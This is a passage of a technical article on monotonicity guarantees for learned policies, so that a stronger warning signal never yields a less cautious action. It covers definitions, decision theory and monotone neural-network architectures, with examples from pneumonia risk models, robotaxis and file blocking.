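# Guaranteeing That a Warning Signal Can Only Make a Learned Policy More Cautious

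## What a one-directional guarantee says

A learned policy is a rule, fitted to data rather than written by hand, that maps what a system observes to an action, such as admitting a patient or blocking a file. Some of its inputs are warnings. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent a stronger warning from making the policy less cautious, although whoever installs the policy will probably assume this can't happen. A one-directional guarantee is a proof that strengthening the warning, with everything else held fixed, cannot lead to a less cautious action.

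A medical project from the mid-1990s shows how the assumption can fail. It aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997) compared eight methods, fitting each to 9,847 patient records and testing it on 4,352 more. One method under study produced readable if-then rules, including a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

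The rule was true of the data. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The records therefore showed how asthmatics fare with intensive care, but a model used to decide who gets that care must predict how they would fare without it.

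Neural networks had given the most accurate predictions, but nobody could interpret them, and the team reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the networks had too. The team dropped the networks and used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could fix that by changing a single weight, the one on asthma, from negative to zero or positive.

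Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the same 14,199 records. It was the most accurate of the five they compared, and it also contained the asthma reversal. It rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer too, probably for the same reason, and the original team had missed both. More accuracy would not have removed the reversal, because the reversal helped make the predictions accurate. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that an insurer setting prices would want the model unchanged. The direction is wrong only for deciding who gets a hospital bed, so the people who will use the model have to set the requirement.

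### The definition

Write w for the warning signal, an input whose increase is meant to make the policy more cautious, and x for all the other inputs together. From these the policy computes a caution score c(w, x), a number that is higher for safer behaviour, and it chooses its action from the score. The policy is monotone in w if

if w ≤ w′, then c(w, x) ≤ c(w′, x) for every x.

In the pneumonia case, w is 1 for a patient with asthma and 0 for one without. The predicted risk of death serves as the caution score, because the hospital admits patients whose predicted risk is high. The logistic regression violated the condition for every x because its negative weight on asthma lowered the score of every asthmatic. If the hospital admits everyone above a fixed threshold, a monotone score also gives monotone decisions, since raising a patient's score can only change the decision from home to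 hospital. With more than two actions, someone must first decide which ones count as more cautious.

The condition is usually called partial monotonicity because it does not restrict how the output responds to x. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) splits the inputs into two groups. The output may never fall when an input in the first group rises, but it may respond in any way to the others. The first group can contain several warnings, in which case w ≤ w′ means that no warning is weaker in w′ than in w. The definition does not apply when one warning rises while another falls.

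The inequality is also weak, because a policy that ignores the warning satisfies it, as does one that admits every patient. A buyer who wants the policy to react to a warning has to ask for that separately.

The guarantee holds "for every x", so it compares two inputs that are identical except for the warning. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, stress this *ceteris paribus* condition and show that average scores can be in the opposite order even when the guarantee holds. In an invented example, a score gives young patients 0.1 without asthma and 0.2 with it, and gives old patients 0.6 without asthma and 0.7 with it, so asthma raises the score at either age. If nine in ten asthmatics are young but only half of the other patients are, the asthmatics average 0.25 and the others 0.35, which is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Wang and Gupta prove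 that, for scores that are never negative, the gap between the averages has a limit that depends on how differently the two groups are distributed over x. They also prove that the averages can be in the right order even when violations for individuals are arbitrarily large. An auditor therefore can't test the guarantee by comparing average scores for flagged and unflagged cases.

A second difficulty is that the guarantee holds all other inputs fixed, but in practice they may change along with the warning. The pneumonia records contain an entry for asthma and also a count of the patient's diseases. If the count includes asthma, developing it changes both inputs, and a guarantee about the asthma entry alone does not cover that. In Caruana and colleagues' model, the curve for the disease count looked flat or even falling between about three and six diseases, though with wide error bars. So the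 total score could still drop when a patient develops asthma, even after the asthma term is repaired. To prevent this, w has to include every input through which the warning reaches the model.

### What a neural network computes

In a logistic regression the sign of one weight gives the direction of an input. A neural network spreads the effect of an input over many weights. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes such a network as a graph of simple operations on numbers. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a constant, called a weight, adds another constant, called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function, called the activation. A very common activation is the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which outputs the larger of zero and the sum:

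ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Units are usually arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next and the last one outputting the score. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit the data. Because ReLU consists of two straight pieces, a network of such units is piecewise linear. Its inputs fall into regions, and within each region the score is a weighted sum with its own slope in w.

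Two ReLU units are enough to make a score fall as the warning w rises. Let h₁ = ReLU(w) and h₂ = ReLU(w − 1), and let the score be c = h₁ − 2h₂. Up to w = 1, the second unit outputs zero and the score rises with slope 1. Beyond that point the slope is 1 − 2 = −1, and at w = 3 the score is −1, below its value of 0 with no warning. If the data contain only warnings between 0 and 1, no test on those data will reveal the fall.

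The negative weight causes the problem here, but a network with a negative weight can still be monotone. With c = 3h₁ − 2h₂, the slopes are 3 and then 1, so the score never falls. Checking the signs of the weights one by one therefore isn't enough to determine whether a network with thousands of weights is monotone.

### A tendency and a guarantee

Reversals are common in networks trained in the ordinary way. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) trained small ReLU networks on four public datasets and kept the best they could find. For each test case, they used a solver to search for a monotonicity counterexample, which is a second input that differs only in the features that should be monotone and whose output is in the wrong order. On a heart-disease dataset, where those features were blood pressure and cholesterol,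 the solver found a counterexample for 98.9 per cent of test cases, although the network classified 85 per cent of patients correctly. It found one for 54.7 per cent of cases in a model of cars' fuel economy, and for only 1.4 per cent when testing capital gains in a model of income. These percentages count cases with any reversal, and some of the reversals may be tiny.

Test accuracy does not reveal the problem. Wang and Gupta trained several models on data from 19,064 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam from undergraduate grades and an admission-test score. For a test score of 15, their neural network gave a student with a grade average of 2.7 a better chance of passing than one with 3.5. It was right on 94.89 per cent of the test data, and a model constrained to be monotone in both inputs was right on 94.97 per cent. Wang and Gupta warn, however, that the constraint can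 lower measured accuracy when the training and test data share a bias. It would probably do so for asthma, because the test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients.

Plotting the model's response is a better check, but it can still mislead. Liu and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS, a dataset of scores for the risk of reoffending, in which the score should be monotone in 4 of the 13 inputs. For one person in the data, they varied each of the four inputs in turn, and all four curves moved in the required direction. Yet changing several inputs together produced a counterexample for that same person. If those changes are made one at a time, at least one step must move the score the wrong way. The first step follows one of the four curves, so the violation must come later, after another input has already changed, which the curves don't cover. Sivaraman and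 colleagues note that checking one feature at a time is enough, but only if the check covers every point of the domain.

Training can push a network towards responding in the right direction. Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, fit a straight line to the network's predictions and add a penalty to the training objective wherever the predictions rise more slowly than the line. Sivaraman and colleagues instead add counterexamples to the training data, which removed an average of 62 per cent of the counterexamples on test data. These methods give soft monotonicity, which means fewer violations but no assurance about untested inputs. Hard monotonicity allows no exceptions within a stated domain, typically a box that sets a lowest and a highest value for each input. The proof does not apply outside the box, so a reader should check its limits first.

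### How this differs from adversarial robustness

Most proofs about neural networks concern robustness, which is easy to confuse with monotonicity. Work on robustness is motivated by adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to flip the network's output. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call a classifier ε-robust at an input if every other input within distance ε gets the same output. Monotonicity instead restricts only the direction of the effect, however large the change or its effect.

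Monotonicity and robustness do not imply each other. An alarm whose score jumps from 0 to 1 when the signal reaches 0.5 is monotone, but it is hardly robust at a signal of 0.499. The designer may well want that jump. The score c = 1 − 0.01w is robust because it changes very little with w, but it falls as w rises, which is the wrong direction. Robustness would not have caught the asthma error either, because asthma is either 0 or 1 and a proof about changes smaller than 1 does not compare those two values.

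Robustness and monotonicity also differ in scope. Robustness concerns the neighbourhood of one input, so researchers usually report it as the share of test inputs for which they could prove it. Monotonicity, as Liu and colleagues observe, concerns the whole domain, which makes it harder to verify. Provable robustness can also vary widely between training runs. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks of identical design to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. Accuracy was nearly the same in all ten, with a mean of 99.47 per cent, but the share of inputs with provable robustness averaged 54.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. Le and Cao did not measure monotonicity, but their results are a reason not to assume that a proof about one trained network still holds after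 retraining.

Both kinds of proof also leave open whether the output is correct. Brau and colleagues note that a network that is confidently wrong at some input can be certified to stay wrong at all nearby inputs. A monotone policy can likewise take too much risk at every level of warning. If the pneumonia score were far too low for everyone, the hospital would send asthmatics and non-asthmatics home alike, and there would be no counterexample to monotonicity.

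A designer can make a network monotone in chosen inputs and also limit how steeply its output can change. The LHCb experiment at CERN adopted such networks, described in *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (2023), to decide in real time which particle collisions to record from a data stream of about 40 terabits per second. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) shows an unconstrained network rejecting candidate particles that had decayed especially far from the collision, although the physicists wanted acceptance only to rise with distance. Monotonicity also helps to keep unusual events unlike any training example, and the limit on steepness protects against calibration errors in the detector.

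### Where the guarantee can sit

A hard guarantee can come from the network's structure, a proof about a trained network, or software around the model. The simplest structural version, according to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), combines weights that are never negative with activations that never decrease. This excludes the faulty two-unit network above, but also the harmless one. A proof leaves the weights unconstrained. A solver searches the trained network for a counterexample and issues a certificate if it can show that none exists. Software can enforce the direction even if the model lacks it. For instance, it can return the highest score the model gives to the same x at the current warning or any weaker one, which Sivaraman and colleagues call the upper envelope. For an agent that acts through tools, the software can be a layer in which a warning removes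 permissions and can never add any.

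## Writing the specification: signals, actions and the order between them

Before proving a directional guarantee, someone has to decide which inputs count as warnings, where the guarantee applies, and which actions count as more cautious than others. If the policy chooses actions probabilistically, the specification also needs a guarantee about the probabilities of those actions. These choices deserve as much scrutiny as the proof, because a proof can succeed as easily for a bad specification as for a good one.

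### Warnings and their domain

An input can serve as a warning only if a higher value is always a reason for more caution. Many raw measurements fail this test. Blood oxygen is a warning when it falls, so the designer has to flip its sign. Body temperature T is dangerous in both directions, so neither sign works. The designer can replace it with two warnings, such as max(0, T − 37) for fever and max(0, 36 − T) for chilling, and require monotonicity in both. The designer then has to remove the raw temperature from x, or it would change along with the warnings. The guarantee now covers a worsening fever, but not a change from fever to chilling, which lowers one warning and raises the other.

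A sensor may produce a value outside the box that the proof covers. A simple solution is to clip each input before the model receives it, replacing any value above the box with the highest allowed value and any value below it with the lowest. Clipping never reverses the order of two warnings, so the proof then extends to every numerical input, although the policy can no longer react to increases beyond the top of the box. The specification must state separately where a missing reading belongs in the order, because a missing reading is not a number.

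### Ranking the actions

Blocking a file is clearly more cautious than releasing it, but actions are harder to rank when the one that looks cautious can itself do harm. On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of service. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check first to be sure of making the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that responses fell behind, and the delays added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of an intersection and forced other drivers to swerve around them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could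 block emergency responders in an earthquake or a fire.

Stopping is therefore not always the safest action. The guarantee only compares inputs with the same x, so a specification can use different caution orders for different values of x. For example, waiting can rank as more cautious than driving on while a car is behind the line, and clearing the intersection can rank as more cautious than stopping once the car is inside it. This works only if x includes the car's position and someone has written down both orders.

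The backlog of confirmation requests is a harder problem. Requesting confirmation is cautious for a single car, but Axios puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars, and the power cut gave many of them the same reason to request it at once. A proof about one car's policy holds everything else fixed, including what the other cars do, so it could be correct and still not cover the harm that occurred.

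When people cannot agree on how two actions compare, the caution order is only partial, and the wording of the promise matters. Suppose that pulling over to the kerb is more cautious than stopping in the lane, and that nobody can say how handing control to a remote operator compares with either. A policy pulls over at a low warning, hands over control at a medium one and stops in the lane at a high one. Neither step leads to an action ranked below the previous one, yet the policy is less cautious at the high warning than at the low one. An auditor who compared only neighbouring levels would miss this. A safer specification requires the action under the stronger warning to be *at least as cautious* as the action under the weaker one, which also forbids moves between actions that nobody has ranked against each other.

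A single caution score cannot express a partial order, because one of any two different numbers is larger. A designer who wants to keep some actions unranked can use several scores, such as one for speed and one for distance from other vehicles, and require each to be monotone.

### Policies that act at random

Some policies compute a probability for each action and then draw one. The natural promise for them uses first-order stochastic dominance, a way of ranking whole probability distributions. Number the actions from 1, the least cautious, to n, the most cautious. The policy satisfies the promise if, whenever w ≤ w′,

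P(action ≥ k | w′, x) ≥ P(action ≥ k | w, x) for every k and every x.

For any level of caution in the ranking, a stronger warning never reduces the probability of choosing an action at least that cautious. The course notes *Monotonicity of value function and optimal policies* (2023) give an example with four outcomes, ordered from lowest to highest, in which the probabilities 0, ¼, ¼, ½ dominate the even split ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼.

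The probability of landing below the line is one minus the probability of landing on or above it, so a stronger warning can never raise it. If the harmful actions are the ones below some line, a stronger warning cannot make a harmful action more likely. The guarantee holds for every line, so the people negotiating it do not have to agree on where harm begins. The course notes also prove that one distribution dominates another exactly when every function that never decreases along the ranking has at least as high an expected value under the first as under the second. A stronger warning therefore cannot raise expected harm under any measure of harm that never increases with caution.

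A guarantee about average caution alone would be much weaker. Suppose three actions score 0, 1 and 2 for caution, and the policy always takes the middle one when there is no warning. With a warning, it takes the most cautious action 70 per cent of the time and the least cautious one 30 per cent of the time. Average caution rises from 1 to 1.4, but the probability of the least cautious action rises from zero to 30 per cent. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) raises the same objection to training language models to limit only the mean cost of their outputs. Its method instead uses a dominance constraint, so that high costs become less probable across the whole distribution. That constraint compares the trained model with a reference model, whereas a directional guarantee compares one policy with itself at two levels of warning.

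A policy that satisfies dominance may still block a file under a weak warning and, by chance, release the same file under a strong one, because dominance does not order individual draws. If the ranking is total, the designer can prevent this by drawing one random number u between 0 and 1 for each case and choosing the least cautious action whose cumulative probability reaches u. For a fixed u, a stronger warning then never gives a less cautious action. This in effect makes u part of x, so the policy is deterministic again.

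### A monotone score can give the wrong action

Many policies score each available action by how strongly they favour it and take the action with the highest score, without computing a caution score. Even if a warning must lower the score of every harmful action, such a policy can still respond to the warning by choosing a worse action.

Suppose action A is mildly harmful and action B severely harmful. Without a warning, A scores 3 and B scores 2, so the policy takes A. A warning lowers A's score to 0 and B's to 1. Both scores fall, as required, but the policy now takes B. The problem remains if the policy chooses at random using softmax, a common method that makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its score. The warning then raises the probability of B from 27 to 73 per cent.

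A threshold on a single caution score, like the hospital's rule for admitting pneumonia patients, avoids the problem. With more than two actions, the designer fixes several cut-offs in advance, and the policy takes a more cautious action each time the score passes one. The cut-offs may depend on x, but they must not rise with w. More generally, any rule that computes the action from one monotone score preserves the order if a higher score never gives a less cautious action. Rules that compare cases need more care. If a hospital has ten free beds and admits the ten patients with the highest scores, a patient cannot lose a bed because her own warning rises, but she can lose it because another patient's warning rises.

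Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, ran into a related problem while looking for a way to retrain a policy without losing its safety. They wanted the policy's most probable action to be safe in every state where some action is unsafe. That condition is either true or false, which makes it hard to optimise by small adjustments, so they used a smooth substitute, or surrogate: the total probability of all the safe actions. They then showed that the surrogate can rise while safety is lost. With two safe actions and one unsafe one, consider these two policies:

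| | Safe action 1 | Safe action 2 | Unsafe action | Total for safe actions | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | safe |
| After | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.61 | unsafe |

Probability has moved from one safe action to the other, so the more likely safe action is now less likely than the unsafe one. Anisimov and colleagues compare two versions of a policy, but a warning could shift the probabilities of a single policy in the same way.

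Their remedy is to set a minimum level for the surrogate. If the total probability of the M safe actions exceeds M/(1 + M), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1 + M), while the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action must be safe. With two safe actions, the total must exceed two thirds, which neither policy in the table achieves. With ten, it must exceed about 91 per cent, so the test becomes very strict when there are many safe actions.

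The result depends on the policy always taking its most probable action, which Anisimov and colleagues state as an assumption. If the policy instead sampled actions according to their probabilities, the second version would be slightly safer than the first, with a 39 per cent chance of acting unsafely compared with 40 per cent. Which version is safer therefore depends on how the policy chooses its actions. A specification is incomplete if it covers the model's outputs but not how the deployed system turns them into actions.

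### When the best policy is monotone

A guarantee can also forbid the right decision, so it is worth asking when an ideal decision-maker would satisfy it anyway. The classical answer is Topkis's theorem, from the theory of optimisation. Let v(w, a) be the value of taking action a when the warning is w, with everything else fixed. The function v has increasing differences if

v(w′, a′) − v(w′, a) ≥ v(w, a′) − v(w, a)

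whenever w′ > w and a′ is more cautious than a. This means that the advantage of the more cautious action never shrinks as the warning grows. The theorem, as Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Interval dominance based structural results for Markov decision process*, states it, is that some choice of best action then never decreases as w rises.

To prove this, let a be the most cautious of the best actions at w. Its advantage over any less cautious action is at least zero. By increasing differences, that advantage is still at least zero at w′, so no less cautious action beats a there. The most cautious of the best actions at w′ is therefore at least as cautious as a. This guarantee can fail in practice if the policy breaks ties arbitrarily, because it could choose the more cautious of two equally good actions at w and the less cautious one at w′. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision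 Processes* (2015) states the theorem for the largest and the smallest of the tied actions.

The condition also explains the failure with A and B. A, the more cautious action, scored one point higher than B before the warning and one point lower after it. If the warning had lowered B's score by at least as much as A's, the policy would still have chosen A. Increasing differences is also enough for a softmax policy, because it implies that the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one never decreases along the caution order, which in turn implies first-order stochastic dominance.

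A small example shows where increasing differences might come from. A policy has to release or block a file that is either harmless or malicious, with these values:

| | Harmless file | Malicious file |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −90 |
| Block | 0 | 0 |

The advantage of blocking is −10 for a harmless file and 90 for a malicious one. The policy has access only to the probability p that the file is malicious, so the expected advantage of blocking is 90p − 10(1 − p) = 100p − 10. This grows with p and is positive when p exceeds 0.1. If a warning raises p from 0.02 to 0.30, the best action changes from release to block. This conclusion depends on blocking helping more when the file is malicious and on the warning making malice more likely.

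Quah and Strulovici (2009), in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, prove a version for any number of states, ordered here from harmless to dangerous. It requires that the ratio of each state's probability after the warning to its probability before never decreases as the states become more dangerous. With two states, this only means that p does not fall.

Real detectors can violate that requirement. For example, a smoke sensor might output its maximum reading of 100 when its wiring fails, so that a reading of 80 nearly always means fire but 100 usually means a fault. An ideal policy might evacuate the building at 80 and send a technician at 100, but a monotone policy could not. The designer can either have the policy evacuate at 100 too, or detect the fault separately and remove it from the warning signal.

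Quah and Strulovici prove that if the signal and the values meet the conditions, then for every decision rule there is a monotone rule that does at least as well in every state of the world. The result does not depend on how probable the states are, so two people with very different views of the risk could both accept a monotonicity constraint. It assumes a single signal and a finite, totally ordered set of actions. It also concerns the best available rules, which training may not find.

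### A weaker condition that still works

Increasing differences is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Krishnamurthy uses a weaker condition, which compares only neighbouring actions a and a + 1:

v(w′, a + 1) − v(w′, a) ≥ α [v(w, a + 1) − v(w, a)] whenever w′ > w.

The factor α must be positive and must not decrease as a increases, but it may otherwise vary. With α = 1, the condition reduces to increasing differences. When there are only two actions, the condition ensures that once the cautious action is at least as good as the other, it stays at least as good at every higher warning level, although its advantage may shrink or grow.

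One of Krishnamurthy's examples has two actions and six states, which one can read as warning levels. The immediate rewards are 1, 3.5, 6, 6, 11 and 43 for the first action and 0, 2, 3, 6, 12 and 63 for the second. The second action's advantage is therefore −1, −1.5, −3, 0, 1 and 20. This advantage falls at first, so the increasing differences condition fails, but the weaker condition holds with α = 20. The full example also counts future rewards, and its best policy takes the first action in states 1 to 4 and the second in states 5 and 6.

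This condition is a convenient test for a property that Quah and Strulovici call interval dominance. The property applies when, at the weaker warning, a more cautious action is at least as good as a less cautious one and every action ranked between them. At the stronger warning, the more cautious action must then still be at least as good as the less cautious one, and strictly better if it was strictly better before. Quah and Strulovici prove that interval dominance is enough to make the best choice monotone on every unbroken range of actions, and that no weaker property is enough when there are finitely many actions.

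Because interval dominance gives its guarantee only over unbroken ranges of actions, disabling an action in the middle can make the policy less cautious when the warning is stronger. Suppose three actions, from least to most cautious, have values 2, 4 and 3 at a weak warning and 2, 4 and 1 at a strong one. Interval dominance holds, and the middle action is best at both warnings. If an operator then disables the middle action, the best remaining choice is the most cautious action at the weak warning and the least cautious one at the strong warning. Increasing differences would have prevented this, because it compares every pair of actions. An operator who expects to disable individual actions later should ask for this stricter condition.

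### Warnings that never arrive

A directional guarantee prevents anyone from making the policy less cautious by adding a warning, but it doesn't protect against someone removing one. The same inequality implies that removing a warning can never make the policy more cautious, so an attacker who wants less caution can suppress the signal without risking the opposite effect.

A more informative warning makes this worse. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 cases are harmful, and that 100 cases carry a warning, of which 40 are harmful. Only 10 of the 900 cases without a warning are then harmful, or 1.1 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of all cases. A policy that follows the evidence will treat a case without a warning as less risky than average. If risk is above average when the warning is present, it must be below average when the warning is absent. An attacker who suppresses the warning therefore gets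 more lenient treatment than if nobody had installed the detector.

The designer can keep the risk estimate at 5 per cent for every case without a warning, rather than lowering it. The detector can then only add caution compared with a policy that has no detector. However, the policy will stop more of the harmless cases, because it acts as if 45 of the 900 cases without a warning were harmful when only 10 are.

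When a suppressed warning leaves a visible gap, a better defence is to treat the missing reading at least as cautiously as the strongest warning. This rule corresponds to a condition for classifiers whose subjects can hide unfavourable facts. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls such a classifier truthful if hiding a feature never improves a person's result. This is a monotonicity condition, ordered from hiding more to revealing more. One of the paper's methods is a logistic regression in which all features and weights are positive, so each reported feature can only help.

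Readings also go missing innocently, which makes the problem harder. Krishnaswamy and colleagues describe a college that receives scores from two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, each either high or low. The college would ideally admit an applicant who took only the ACT and did well, but reject one with a low SAT score and a high ACT score. It cannot do both, because the second applicant can leave out the SAT score and look like the first. The best truthful classifier in the example rejects both. If scores never went missing innocently, the college could reject everyone with a missing score, and nobody would gain by hiding one.

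Even this defence works only if the system can detect a gap. If the attacker makes the detector report "no warning", or removes the suspicious feature from the file itself, as some malware authors do, the policy receives the same input as in a harmless case and has to give the same response.

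## Networks that are monotone by construction

Once a designer has chosen the warnings and a caution score, the most direct way to guarantee that a warning never lowers the score is to train a network whose architecture prevents this. The guarantee holds for any weights that training might produce, so no solver has to check the result. However, the architecture may also exclude functions the designer wants, and most research on these networks tries to exclude fewer of them.

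### The basic recipe

Suppose for now that every input is a warning. Each layer takes a vector h from the previous layer and outputs σ(Wh + b), where W is the weight matrix, b is the bias vector, and σ is the activation function. The network is monotone if no weight in any layer is negative and σ never decreases.

To prove this, let h and h′ be two inputs to a layer, with h ≤ h′ in every entry. Each entry of Wh is a sum of entries of h multiplied by non-negative numbers, so Wh ≤ Wh′. Adding the same b to both sides preserves the order, whatever the signs of the biases, and so does applying σ. Each layer is therefore monotone, and so are the final scores, because a composition of monotone functions is monotone. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives this argument as an induction over the layers.

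Ordinary training would soon make some weights negative. The usual solution is to train an unrestricted number v and use v² or |v| as the weight. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) traces this method to work by Archer and Wang in 1993. The method is still in use. For example, *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) builds its safety certificates from such networks.

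### Letting the other inputs enter freely

Most policies also have inputs x that are not warnings. The first layer can compute σ(Aw + Bx + b), where the weights A on the warnings are non-negative and the weights B on x can have any sign. For a fixed x, the term Bx + b is a constant bias, so the proof still works. All later weights must be non-negative, because every unit after the first layer may depend on w.

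Runje and Shankaranarayana also describe a design in which an arbitrary network first turns x into features. The warnings enter alongside these features, and all weights from that point on are non-negative. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* uses a similar design for chest X-rays. An ordinary image network processes the X-ray, and a monotone network combines its output with four facts about the patient, two of which must affect the final output in a known direction.

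This design need not restrict how the score depends on x, even though the score can only rise with each feature, because the features can include both x and −x. If x differs between two cases, at least one of these features is higher in the second case and at least one is lower. Monotonicity in the features therefore does not constrain how the scores of cases with different x compare. If the final part can fit every monotone function, the whole network can fit every function that is monotone in w, however it depends on x.

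### Why ReLU units are too weak

A network that follows the recipe with ReLU units can only compute convex functions. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, so its slope can increase but never decrease. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights, or applying ReLU to them, gives another convex function. The score therefore can't rise quickly at first and then level off as a warning grows.

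Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, give the square root as an example. On the interval from 0 to 1, every such network has an error of at least 1/8 somewhere, whatever its size. A convex function with a smaller error everywhere would be below 1/8 at 0 and below 9/8 at 1, so at ¼ it would be below ¾ × 1/8 + ¼ × 9/8 = 3/8. But √¼ is ½, so its error at ¼ would exceed 1/8, a contradiction.

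Convexity also limits how a policy can combine warnings. Suppose the policy should raise an alarm if two detectors both read at least 0.5, but not if only one does. The readings (1, 0) and (0, 1) must then score below the alarm threshold. Because (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between them, a convex score is below the threshold there too, and the policy fails to raise the alarm.

*On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves that ReLU networks with non-negative weights cannot approximate the maximum of two inputs to arbitrary accuracy, even though that function is convex and monotone. In these networks, raising one input never lowers the output's slope in any input. The maximum of two warnings lacks this property, because its slope in the first warning drops from 1 to 0 when the second warning rises above the first. A designer who knows in advance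 that the maximum matters can compute it separately and supply it as an extra warning.

Bakaev and colleagues also show that non-negative weights can make many layers necessary. One example is a running total that adds each new reading and resets to zero whenever it would become negative. To compute this total exactly for n readings, a ReLU network with non-negative weights needs n layers of ReLU units, while an unrestricted ReLU network needs only two.

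### Minimum and maximum

Joseph Sill proposed a repair in 1997. As Mikulincer and Reichman describe it, his network computes weighted sums with non-negative weights and divides them into groups. It takes the largest sum in each group and outputs the smallest of these maxima:

c(w) = minₖ maxⱼ (aₖⱼ · w + bₖⱼ).

The maximum and the minimum are monotone functions, so the network is monotone. The minimum also lets the network represent non-convex functions, such as min(w₁, w₂), which reaches 0.5 only if both detectors do.

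A short construction shows that such a network can fit any finite set of monotone data. Let f(p) be the desired score at each data point p, and give each point its own group. The group contains the constant f(p) and, for each warning i, a steep line f(p) + M(wᵢ − pᵢ). Its maximum equals f(p) as long as no warning exceeds its value at p, and rises steeply once one does. At a data point q, the group belonging to q gives f(q). The group of any point p with warnings at least as strong as those at q gives f(p), which is no lower than f(q) because the data are monotone. All other groups give values above f(q) if M is large enough, so the minimum over the groups is f(q).

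Training such a network is harder. For any one example, a single weighted sum determines the output, and *Advances in the training, pruning and enforcement of shape constraints* (2020) explains that training adjusts only that sum. Sums that dominate early can keep the others from ever improving. Igel (2023), in *Smooth Monotonic Networks*, therefore replaced the maximum and minimum with smooth versions. A common smooth maximum is

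(1/β) log(e^(βz₁) + … + e^(βzₙ)),

which approaches the true maximum as β grows. It strictly increases in every z, so the network remains monotone and every sum receives some training signal. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) uses layers of this kind to speed up an optimisation method, and the Max-Monotone Networks in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* also combine maxima with a final minimum.

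### Units that bend both ways

Runje and Shankaranarayana kept the non-negative weights and changed the activations. Some units in each layer use ReLU, which is convex. Others use its reflection, −ReLU(−z) = min(0, z), which is concave, so its slope never grows as z increases. A third group limits z to the range from −1 to 1, so these units are flat at both ends. None of the three activations decreases as z increases, so the proof of the basic recipe still applies.

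They illustrated the gain with x³ between −1 and 1, which is concave below zero and convex above it. With ReLU alone and non-negative weights, going from 2 units to 32 did not significantly improve the fit, but with the mixed activations the fit improved as they added units. They also proved that networks with mixed activations can approximate every continuous monotone function on a bounded domain. The networks in their proof use only the units that are flat at both ends and may need as many layers as there are inputs, although far fewer layers worked best in their experiments.

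Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, showed that the third group is unnecessary and that four layers are enough for any number of inputs. Their networks alternate between ReLU and its reflection from one layer to the next. Two such layers can imitate a sharp step:

ReLU(min(0, αz) + 1).

This function is 0 for z below −1/α, rises in a straight line to 1 at z = 0, and stays at 1 for larger z. As α grows, it approaches a step at zero, and combinations of such steps can fit any monotone data.

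The same result has a surprising consequence for the signs of the weights. A layer with only non-positive weights reverses the order of its inputs, and another such layer restores it, so an even number of them gives a monotone network. Writing |U| and |V| for the sizes of the weights in two successive layers, the calculation is

−|V| ReLU(−|U|h + b) = |V| min(0, |U|h − b).

The right-hand side has non-negative weights and the reflected activation. Four layers of ReLU units with non-positive weights can therefore approximate every continuous monotone function, whereas ReLU units with non-negative weights can produce only convex ones.

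Sartor and colleagues then removed the restriction on signs from training altogether. Their layer splits its weights into a positive part W⁺ and a negative part W⁻ and computes

W⁺σ(h) + W⁻σ(−h) + b.

Both terms increase with h. The second does so because σ(−h) decreases as h increases and is multiplied by a negative weight.

This layer also trains more easily. Sigmoid units, which output values between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, avoid the convexity problem, but with non-negative weights their sums quickly grow so large that the next layer's output barely changes with its input. Sartor and colleagues measured the average gradient, which training uses to adjust each weight, in untrained networks of 4 and 10 layers. With non-negative weights, the gradient fell from 0.0019 at 4 layers to 0.00099 at 10 for sigmoid units, and grew from 3.54 to 3,311 for ReLU. With the new layer it grew from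 0.010 to 1.259, a much more manageable range.

### Integrating a positive function

Wehenkel and Louppe proposed a different approach in 2019, which Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, summarises as obtaining monotonicity by integrating a strictly positive function. For a single warning that starts at zero, the score can be

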